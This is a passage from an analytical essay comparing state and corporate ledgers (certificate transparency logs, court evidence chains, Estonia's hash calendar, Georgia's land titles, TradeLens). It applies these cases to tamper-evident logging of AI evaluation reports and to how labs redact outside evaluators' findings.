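They would have much more trouble with an entry that Yandex never showed them. If the state ordered Yandex to sign a timestamp for a false certificate and keep the certificate out of the public log, Yandex Browser would still accept the certificate. The policy forbids this, but it doesn't require independent witnesses, and Yandex would be judging its own compliance. Dirksen considers certificate logs ineffective at exposing untrustworthy authorities. That is too sweeping in general, since logs helped to expose Symantec, but the worry is fair where one government can give orders to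 the authority, the log and the browser. Dirksen treats the browser as state-controlled because Russian investors bought it in 2024. The sale alone doesn't prove state control, but a Russian company would find a Russian court order hard to refuse.

The logs also protect only some of the people who trust the root. Yandex Browser had about 22% of the Russian market when Dirksen wrote. Chrome requires log timestamps for certificates from authorities it trusts by default, but not for those from a root the user has installed. A person who follows the ministry's instructions and keeps using Chrome therefore accepts the ministry's certificates whether or not they are logged.

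### Root certificates inside apps

Some people may rely on the root without having installed it, because an Android app can carry its own list of trusted authorities. In *Beyond OS Trust Stores*, Tolley, Morse and Crandall measured how common this is on RuStore, a Russian app shop promoted as an alternative to Google Play. Their crawler found 1,535 apps, and they could download and unpack 1,394 of them. They searched the files for certificates and for settings that change which authorities an app trusts.

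The ministry's root, or a certificate directly below it, was in 399 of the apps (28.6%). It was more common in popular apps. Among the 100 most-downloaded apps for which data were available, those containing it accounted for 81.4% of downloads. In 81 apps the certificate had the same file name and location, which suggests that developers got it with a shared software component and may not have chosen it individually.

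A certificate in an app's files doesn't prove that the app uses it. Only 130 of the 399 apps explicitly set custom trusted authorities in their configuration. Others may load the certificate some other way or ignore it. There were also signs in 294 apps of code that can restrict an app to particular certificates. Tolley and colleagues examined files and did not test live connections, though they cite earlier tests in which several widely used Russian apps accepted certificates issued under the root. They also didn't compare the apps with their Google Play versions, so the certificates may not be specific to RuStore.

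Even an app that uses the root exposes only its own connections, so a shopping app can't give the ministry access to a user's email in another app. But the user can't easily see which authorities an app trusts, and the certificates it accepts don't have to appear in any public log.

### How the banks ended up with the state

For four years the largest banks mostly avoided the state authority. After losing their first suppliers in 2022, they moved to GlobalSign, which began revoking the certificates of sanctioned companies in June 2026. They then moved to HARICA, a Greek academic authority. Mediazona reports that HARICA initially refused to revoke their certificates because it was not "the competent authority to make these legal attributions". On 27 July, the Greek body that supervises certificate authorities appeared to confirm the revocations and referred the case to the country's financial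 sanctions unit.

The banks then briefly used TrustAsia in China. In early August, Mediazona found that seven banks, including Sber and VTB, had begun using the ministry's certificates. T-Bank switched its older address, tinkoff.ru, but left tbank.ru with the American authority Let's Encrypt. Customers who opened the affected sites in foreign browsers got warnings that the connection was not secure, according to CNews' *Рунет 2.0* (2026). Foreign authorities revoked 10,974 certificates belonging to Russian companies between July and November (CNews' *«Руцентр» и ТЦИ* (2026)).

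No published Russian order is known to have forced the seven banks to switch. The pressure came largely from sanctions, which made foreign authorities unwilling or unable to serve them. This weakens the idea that a choice of operators under different legal authorities will protect an evaluator whose report somebody wants to keep out, because several governments can want the same customer excluded, and an operator that would like to stay neutral is still subject to a supervisor. The choice helped the banks for four years but did not protect them permanently.

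A draft decree described in *Интернет по паспорту* (Antipov, 2026) would turn the certificate authority into a state information system and require government bodies and state enterprises to use its certificates. Private companies could join voluntarily. The decree could take effect on 1 March 2027. The ministry would keep a register of the certificates it had issued, including those it had cancelled early, and anyone could read the open part for free. The register would help people check a certificate, but without published hashes the ministry could alter an old entry unnoticed.

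In October the banks' trade association asked the ministry to require installation of the root certificate whenever customers download or update a banking app, as CNews' *Банкиры требуют предустанавливать на смартфоны российские сертификаты безопасности вместе с банковскими приложениями* (2026) reported. The association wants this because its members' websites don't open properly without the certificate. Once many services depend on a state's record, private companies may start asking for the mandate themselves.

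### Europe's dispute over Article 45

The European Union came closer than any other democracy to dictating which certificates browsers trust. Its eIDAS Regulation provides for qualified website authentication certificates (QWACs), which confirm the legal identity of whoever runs a website. Companies approved by a national supervisor issue these certificates. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a revised Article 45 that would require browsers to recognise QWACs and display the identity they contain.

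Supporters reasonably complained that a handful of mostly American companies decide which certificate authorities work on the web, and that a European authority they reject has little recourse. Browsers had also stopped showing company names prominently in the address bar, so visitors couldn't easily see who ran a shopping or banking site. Approved European providers already undergo audits, answer to a public supervisor and can be liable for damage, so supporters saw no reason why a private browser maker should overrule that system.

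Security researchers and browser makers thought the proposal could make interception easier. A browser normally stops trusting an authority quickly if it issues false certificates, but under the proposal it might have had to keep trusting the authority because a government still did. Any of the 27 member states could approve an authority whose certificates could affect users in all the others. In 2022 EFF, an American digital rights group, listed the plan alongside the Russian and Kazakh roots as an attempt to create borders within the internet. By late 2023 some 500 researchers had signed an open letter against the near-final text, and Mozilla and other technology companies had published their own objections.

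The text barred mandatory requirements for QWACs beyond those in the regulation. Critics feared that browsers could then no longer insist that a certificate appear in public logs. In that case, a government could have used the same law to make browsers accept a certificate and to remove the main way for outsiders to find out that it existed.

The final regulation, adopted in April 2024, kept the duty to recognise QWACs and the bar on extra requirements. However, its recitals, which guide how courts read the law, leave browsers free to secure websites and encrypt traffic with whatever technology they consider most appropriate. The Commission also declared that the article doesn't regulate how browsers set up encrypted connections. Article 45a allows a browser to act against a certificate if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach. The browser has to notify the Commission and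 the national supervisor. If the supervisor decides not to withdraw the certificate's qualified status, the supervisor asks the browser to end its measures.

The Commission got the identity display it wanted, and the researchers got an assurance that browsers may keep their own security rules. That assurance is mostly in recitals and a declaration, which are less binding than an article.

Technical standards written since then follow the milder reading. In one arrangement, a single certificate has to satisfy both the browser's rules and the European ones. In the other, the website uses an ordinary certificate for encryption and links it to a separate QWAC, which the browser uses only to show the owner's name. In both, the browser makes its usual security checks before it consults the EU's lists of approved providers. No government is known to have used Article 45 to intercept traffic. However,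 neither arrangement has been tested by a dispute in which a browser distrusts an authority that a member state insists on defending.

### Evidence chains in Chinese courts

China's internet courts, which hear online disputes such as copyright claims, first accepted evidence recorded on public blockchains and then built their own. In June 2018 the Hangzhou Internet Court accepted saved copies of a web page as evidence that a company had copied an article. A commercial service had saved the page and recorded its hash on Bitcoin and on Factom, another public chain. The court checked whether the hash matched, how the service had captured the page, and whether the service was independent of the parties.

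Later that year the Hangzhou and Beijing courts launched evidence platforms on permissioned blockchains, and Guangzhou followed in 2019. The nodes of Beijing's Tianping ("balance") Chain belong to courts, notary offices, forensic institutions and technology companies, including Baidu. An outside evidence service must meet the court's technical and management rules before it can connect. This system is convenient for a party in a lawsuit because the court can compare a file with its recorded hash in moments.

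The legal effect comes from rules that the Supreme People's Court introduced in August 2021. If a file matches its record on a blockchain, a court may presume that the file hasn't been altered since it was recorded, unless the other side produces enough evidence to the contrary. When a party raises a reasoned objection, the court considers whether the platform has an interest in the case and whether it meets official standards. If a party gives good reason to doubt that the data were genuine before they were recorded, the court looks at where they came from and how they were collected.

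The nodes belong to different institutions, but all of them are subject to Chinese authorities, so a state order could bind them all as if they were one operator. Outsiders can't keep their own copy of the whole chain. A litigant who saved a file and its receipt might expose a later change to that one entry, but would have to raise it before the same court system that oversees the platform. This weakness matters little in a copyright dispute between two companies, but it would matter a great deal if the evidence embarrassed the government.

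Official accounts of these platforms tend to emphasise how many records they hold. The Supreme People's Court has reported billions of records on its national judicial chain. These totals show that courts and companies use the system, but not how often a hash was decisive in a case or how often a judge rejected one.

### Estonia's hash calendar

Estonia started with a different worry, that one of its own officials, or an intruder with an official's access, might alter a government file. After large cyberattacks in 2007, it tested a linked timestamping system from the Estonian company Guardtime, and began using it in government registers in 2012. The system has since protected records including those for inheritance, health, business registration and the courts.

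The system depends on a hash calendar, a tree with one entry for every second since the start of 1970. Each second, Guardtime combines the hashes that customers have submitted into a Merkle tree and puts its root in the calendar as that second's entry. The path through the calendar to an entry gives the entry's position, and therefore its time. In a small calendar with eight entries numbered from 0, the path to entry 5 turns right, left and right, because 5 is 101 in binary, where 1 means right and 0 means left. The real tree is less regular, but its shape depends only on how many seconds have passed, so a reader can still work out the time from the path. Guardtime can't put a different time on a proof without making the path invalid.

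About once a month, Guardtime publishes the calendar's latest root in newspapers, including the *Financial Times*. After that, an official who replaced a 2015 health record could get only a current date for the new version, and not even the company could backdate it.

Someone who holds a record and its proof can check both against the hash published in the *Financial Times*, but the records are private, so most outsiders can't. Nor can they tell from the hash whether an agency deleted a file or never registered it, and the agency decides which files to register. The system is good at detecting secret edits, provided someone compares the file with its original proof.

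Guardtime's calendar has more in common with Haber and Stornetta's linked timestamps from 1991 than with Bitcoin, although Estonia's government and Guardtime have marketed the system as a blockchain. The calendar has no competing miners and no public that votes on entries, and it seems to work without them. Enthusiasts sometimes describe the whole Estonian state as running on a blockchain, and the institute that maintains X-Road, the network through which Estonian agencies exchange data, has had to explain that X-Road isn't one.

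### Georgia's land titles

Georgia used the Bitcoin blockchain as its outside record. In 2016 its National Agency of Public Registry began a pilot with Bitfury, a bitcoin mining and blockchain software company. When the agency issued an extract from the land register, the system hashed it and put the hash in a permissioned ledger. It then anchored that ledger in the Bitcoin blockchain. An owner could later check that the extract was the one the agency had issued.

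By 2018 the project's backers were reporting about 1.5 million recorded titles. The documented achievement is the timestamping of extracts, which is useful because an official who later changed a title could not make the new version match the old anchor. The agency remained the only body that could register an owner. If an official accepted a forged deed, Bitcoin would preserve the mistake, and if an official refused a valid one, Bitcoin would show nothing.

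Much of the publicity was about later stages, in which people would buy and sell land through programs on the blockchain, but this does not appear to have become the normal way to transfer property. Georgia had digitised its register years earlier and already had a reputation for fast, honest registration. People who say the blockchain ended corruption in land titles are therefore crediting it with earlier reforms. Bitfury had an obvious interest in gaining a government customer for Bitcoin.

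### The cases compared

| Record | Who could rewrite it | Who could refuse an entry | Who outside the state could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia: logs of national certificates | Yandex, perhaps under a state order | the ministry or Yandex | anyone who saved the log, but not if Yandex kept a certificate out of it |
| Kazakhstan: 2019 certificate | no public record to rewrite | no public record to enter | researchers who probed the network |
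| EU: lists of approved providers | each member state, for its own list | national supervisors | browser makers and readers of certificate logs |
| China: court evidence chains | the courts and the operators they admit | the courts | a party that kept its own file and receipt |
| Estonia: government registers | the agency, but detectably once the root is in print | the agency, or Guardtime by withholding a proof | anyone with the record, its proof and the newspaper |
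| Georgia: land titles | the agency and Bitfury, but detectably once anchored | the agency | an owner with the extract and its proof |

In Estonia and Georgia, outside publication helps protect records against rewriting. The people who keep the register can't change the newspaper or the Bitcoin blockchain, so someone who holds an old document can prove that the register's record has changed. Outside publication doesn't help a person whose entry the agency refused.

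Outside readers matter more for entries that are false from the start. Europe's critics fought over certificate logs because browser makers and domain owners read them and can act on what they find. Russia's logs are formally as open, but the browsers that outsiders control don't use them, and a foreign reader who found a false certificate could not make Yandex Browser reject it. Reading a log has more effect when the reader can withdraw trust, as Apple, Google and Mozilla did with Kazakhstan's root.

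Having a choice of operators helps when one refuses service. Of these cases, only the market for website certificates offers a real choice, and the Russian banks used that choice for four years. Courts in China and registries in Estonia and Georgia offer no alternative, which is normal because people need a single official answer from courts and land registers. Evaluation reports don't need a single official answer, since two logs can hold conflicting counts of hacking tasks without causing any legal difficulty.

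### How much a few cases can support

No government is known to have rewritten old entries in any of the five records in the table (Kazakhstan had none to rewrite), but this is weak evidence that such tampering is rare. Even if governments had tampered with 45% of all such records, five picked at random would all be untampered about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The five are also not a random sample, and nobody would have heard of tampering in the records where it is hardest to detect.

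The pattern in the table may arise partly because trustworthy record-keepers are more likely to publish evidence abroad, and not only because publication makes them behave well. Estonia and Georgia are small states that wanted to convince citizens and investors of their honesty, so they had a reason to publish. A government planning to edit its records would be unlikely to buy space in the *Financial Times*. A law that imposed outside publication on an unwilling agency might therefore achieve less.

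The mandates differ too much to count as repeated tests of one policy. Europe's mandate binds browsers, which read certificates, rather than the companies that issue them. Estonia's system constrains the state's own agencies. In Russia, sanctions had much of the effect that a mandate would otherwise have had. None of these governments made private companies record unfavourable facts about themselves, as evaluation reporting would require.

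America's clinical trials registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, is a closer match on that point, and it complicates the case against state control. A government agency runs it without a blockchain, yet DeVito and colleagues could use it to expose overdue trials, including the government's own. People can use a state-run record to expose the state's failures if anyone may copy it. The Russian case is more worrying because a single government has power over the authority that issues certificates, the company that logs them and the browser used to check whether the log is acceptable.

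## Ledgers imposed by one company or a few

A lab could start an evaluation log now, without a law requiring it. It already has the files and publishes the system cards, and a log needs only one server. But the lab would be keeping the record of its own failures, much as Yandex keeps the log that its own browser relies on.

### When the lab runs the log

Suppose the lab that built the snapshot opens a log and invites evaluators to use it. The lab writes the entry rules, so it can admit only evaluators it has hired and turn away the independent researcher who counted 40 successes. Only the lab holds the log's signing key, so nobody else can issue a receipt. The lab can also leave a submission unanswered or switch the server off.

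Outside witnesses and anchoring would stop the lab from rewriting old entries unnoticed, showing the regulator a different history, or backdating a report to before the last anchor. Someone who stole the signing key could add entries but couldn't replace old ones. Evaluators would still need to create their own keys. If the lab created those keys, it could register a report in an evaluator's name, and the witnesses would sign the new state because they don't read entries.

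Witnesses and anchors can't make the lab accept a report or show whether the lab received one. The evaluator could submit the report through the regulator, who could then confirm that it had arrived. The SCITT standard would let everyone see a rule that excluded critics, but wouldn't prevent the exclusion.

A shutdown does less damage if somebody has copied the log. The anchor alone cannot replace a copy, because nobody can reconstruct the entries from a 32-byte root. A million entries of 500 bytes each take up only 500 megabytes, so any university could keep a copy. The copy would preserve the old entries, but evaluators would need another log for new ones.

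A witnessed log run by the lab would still be better than the change logs labs now keep on their websites, because the lab couldn't edit it without being noticed. It would be reliable evidence of which entries the lab had accepted.

### TradeLens

Rival labs might hesitate to use a log that one of them ran. Container shipping companies faced a similar choice in 2018, when the Danish carrier Maersk and the technology company IBM launched TradeLens, a permissioned ledger for shipping records. Carriers, ports and customs offices used it to share documents and track containers between companies.

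Maersk and IBM first planned a joint venture, then settled for a looser collaboration in which they jointly owned the intellectual property. IBM supplied the technology, and Maersk put its share of the work into a subsidiary separate from its shipping line. Large carriers could run their own nodes and an advisory board represented the industry, but the two founders decided whether the service continued.

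Rolf Habben Jansen, the head of the German carrier Hapag-Lloyd, objected in 2018 that a platform for the whole industry couldn't also belong to Maersk and IBM. Few carriers joined that year, and an IBM executive conceded that without them there was no product. In 2019 MSC, CMA CGM, Ocean Network Express and Hapag-Lloyd signed up. Together with Maersk they carried more than half of the world's container cargo. MSC and CMA CGM did not finish connecting their systems until October 2020. Meanwhile, the Chinese carrier COSCO and others were building a competing non-profit network, which Hapag-Lloyd also joined.

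Maersk and IBM announced in November 2022 that they would close TradeLens, and it went offline early in 2023. Maersk said the platform worked but couldn't meet its financial targets because the whole industry had not cooperated. Many outsiders blamed Maersk's ownership, which probably delayed TradeLens by a year or more at the start but can't be the whole explanation, since four of Maersk's biggest rivals did join. The carriers ran their own nodes, but these didn't keep the service going after Maersk and IBM gave it up.

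If a competitor ran the log, a lab would have good reason to raise Habben Jansen's objection. Commitments would hide the lab's test results, but the competitor would still see when the lab registered each plan. Nine new plans in one week might reveal that a release was near. If customers insisted on receipts, the competitor could also withhold the lab's receipt just before the launch.

The comparison fails on size because an evaluation log needs fewer participants than TradeLens did. TradeLens needed most of the industry to join because a container passes through many companies, and a customer who could follow only half the journey would gain little. An evaluation log is useful even if only one lab reports to it, so labs could use different logs. A log also doesn't need to earn the sort of income that Maersk and IBM wanted.

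In another respect, labs would be harder to recruit than carriers were. Carriers could benefit from TradeLens because customers like to know where their cargo is, whereas a lab gains nothing by recording that its model failed a safety test. A neutral operator would remove one reason for labs to stay out, but someone would still have to give them an incentive to join.

### How browsers made certificate logging compulsory

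Browser makers gave certificate authorities a strong reason to use public logs. From 2015, Google's Chrome showed a company's name in the address bar only if the certificate that supplied it was logged. In 2016 Chrome required logging for all new Symantec certificates, because Symantec had issued some for Google's domains without permission. Chrome extended the rule to every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Apple introduced a similar rule that October, and Mozilla's Firefox followed on desktop computers in February 2025.

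Visitors to a website whose certificate breaks the rule see a full-page warning, so certificate authorities had to comply to keep their customers. Emily Stark and colleagues, several of them at Google, studied the change in *Does Certificate Transparency Break the Web?* (2019) and concluded that sites had adopted logging widely "with minimal breakage". Most website owners didn't have to do anything, because the authorities handled the logging. The rule also applied only to new certificates, so old ones could be left to expire.

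Central enforcement led to some trouble. In November 2016, a bug caused copies of Chrome more than about ten weeks old to reject valid Symantec certificates. The websites' owners had done nothing wrong and could only wait for Google to fix the bug.

Chrome now requires promises from two logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. At least two different companies must run those logs, because one dishonest manager or one court order could affect every log that a single company runs. Until April 2022, one of the promises had to come from a Google log, so authorities needed Google's help to issue any certificate that Chrome would accept.

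The system is still concentrated in 2026. Google is one of the few log operators that browsers accept, and it also decides which logs count in Chrome. Mozilla built Firefox's list from Chrome's. Running a log brings in no money and can take a lot of work. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, announced in 2025 that it would close its older logs in early 2026 and continue with a cheaper design. Closing a log doesn't invalidate certificates, because each certificate also comes with another operator's promise to log it.

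Google makes a browser, runs logs and approves other companies' logs, the same combination of roles that Yandex has in Russia. But Google doesn't own the whole record. Cloudflare, DigiCert and others keep logs that Google can't edit and anyone can copy, and Apple decides for itself which logs to accept. If Google dropped a competitor's log from Chrome's list without good reason, certificate authorities would probably stop using that log, but the old entries would remain and everyone could see what Google had done.

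The browser makers require nearly all certificates to be recorded, though other organisations hold much of the record. This is good evidence that a powerful company can require entries without controlling the only ledger, but weaker evidence that a ledger of AI evaluations would be complete. Chrome rejects unlogged certificates, so their owners have a reason to log them, whereas a lab can keep a bad result to itself. A similar rule for AI would have to reject any model without a logged result for every test on a fixed list, and the lab could still hide additional tests.

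### What labs let evaluators publish

Labs already have some control over the reports that outside evaluators would put in such logs. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff can use the company's internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into those categories.

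These terms are better than the ones METR had before. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report when Anthropic still had the right to block the review's publication. Anthropic made no redactions. After hearing Anthropic's comments, METR changed some wording and improved a method, but it did not change its conclusions.

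Redaction had a much larger effect on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR describes Anthropic's right to redact as covering any non-public information, which sounds broader than a few agreed categories. However, METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material.

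A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions on 27 November. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that it could not provide the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The commercial reason is plausible, and withholding the details might even help safety if they would speed up a race between labs, but the committee has to take Anthropic's word for that too.

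In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

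Evaluators work under different terms. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI will see Transluce's report before publication and may request redactions. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models. It can give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and will publicly list the access requests that OpenAI refused.

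Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), don't allow OpenAI to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the pilot.

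### What a timestamp would show about a redaction

An evaluator could commit to its full report before the lab sees it, hashing each finding separately so that readers can check a redacted version. Suppose the report has 30 findings. The evaluator timestamps the root hash on 1 March, then sends the lab a copy of the report. On 20 April it publishes 18 findings and only the hashes of the other 12.

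Readers learn that all 30 findings existed by 1 March, that nobody has since reworded the 18 they can read, and that publication came 50 days later. If the Commons committee had such a root for METR's report, it could check any full copy it later obtained against it.

As with any redaction, someone has to read the full text to judge whether the lab was right to remove the 12 findings. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes how METR did this for a different document in March, after Anthropic gave it an unredacted copy.

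The 50 days are also ambiguous, because the lab may have asked for a delay or the evaluator may have been slow. A second timestamp would help. If the lab signed its list of requested changes and the evaluator timestamped the list on 10 March, readers would know the lab had replied within nine days. A lab might not want to sign such a list, so an evaluator would do well to require the signature in the contract.

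Changes in wording need a different check from deletions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, the company's research had "not yet" sped up by a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. If Anthropic had hashed the private report sentence by sentence, readers would have seen a gap wherever it had cut a caveat, but they could not have known that the missing sentence made the one beside it less certain. If it had rewritten the passage instead, the public text would not have matched the original hash, and only someone with both versions could have judged whether the change mattered.

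A timestamp also can't record what an evaluator decided to leave out. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses such decisions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot, and none could veto the final report. But METR depends on good relations with such companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. These decisions may have been reasonable, but they shaped the report before there was a final draft to hash.

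METR had also let each company leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its private information. If METR had timestamped a numbered commitment for each company at the start, an unopened one would have shown that something was missing. A company that wanted to be able to leave silently might then have refused to take part. OpenAI could likewise object to a commitment covering results that Transluce can't publish, even though the hash reveals nothing about them. The original agreement therefore needs to give the evaluator the right to timestamp its work.

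### Who could refuse an unlogged model

No company stands between AI models and their users quite the way a browser does between websites and visitors. People usually reach a lab's model through the lab's own app or website, so the lab can serve them without anyone else checking a log.

Cloud providers come closest to being able to impose a ledger on AI labs. Lennart Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that governments could have these companies check who is training the largest models and cut off those who break the rules. A provider could similarly refuse to run a model unless its hash appeared in several logs with a result for each required test. Software could check this automatically, as Chrome does for website certificates. But Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google builds frontier models of its own,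 so each might be too lenient with its partner or too strict with a rival. A lab with its own data centres could also avoid the check.

Insurers have less of a stake in any one lab. In *Underwriting Superintelligence* (2025), Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang propose that insurers push AI companies towards common standards and audits, much as fire insurers once encouraged safer buildings. (Kvist and Dattani founded a company that sells AI insurance.) An insurer could require log entries before issuing a policy. Unlike a browser, it can often refuse to pay a claim if the customer hid something important when buying the policy. A lab with eight undisclosed failures would then risk losing its cover when it needed it. This only works if the lab wants insurance, and the richest labs may prefer to bear their own losses.

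Large customers could put the same condition in their contracts. The most influential is probably the US government, whose budget office told agencies in December 2025 to ask suppliers of language models for documents such as model cards. The office could tell agencies to ask for receipts from public logs too. Customers who use a model over the internet would also need an attestation to know that the model they get is the one in the logs.

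Regulators have legal power that the others lack. White's letter shows how little a polite request can achieve. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz backs a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to publish its own proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. A regulator could do as Chrome does and require entries in several independent logs run by other organisations.

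A company that imposes a ledger on AI labs will need a rule that is easy to check. To enforce certificate logging, Chrome only has to verify a few signatures and count the log operators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Until there is an agreed measure, a cloud provider or insurer could use a program to check that a lab had logged a result for each required test, but not to determine whether those results showed that the model was safe to release.
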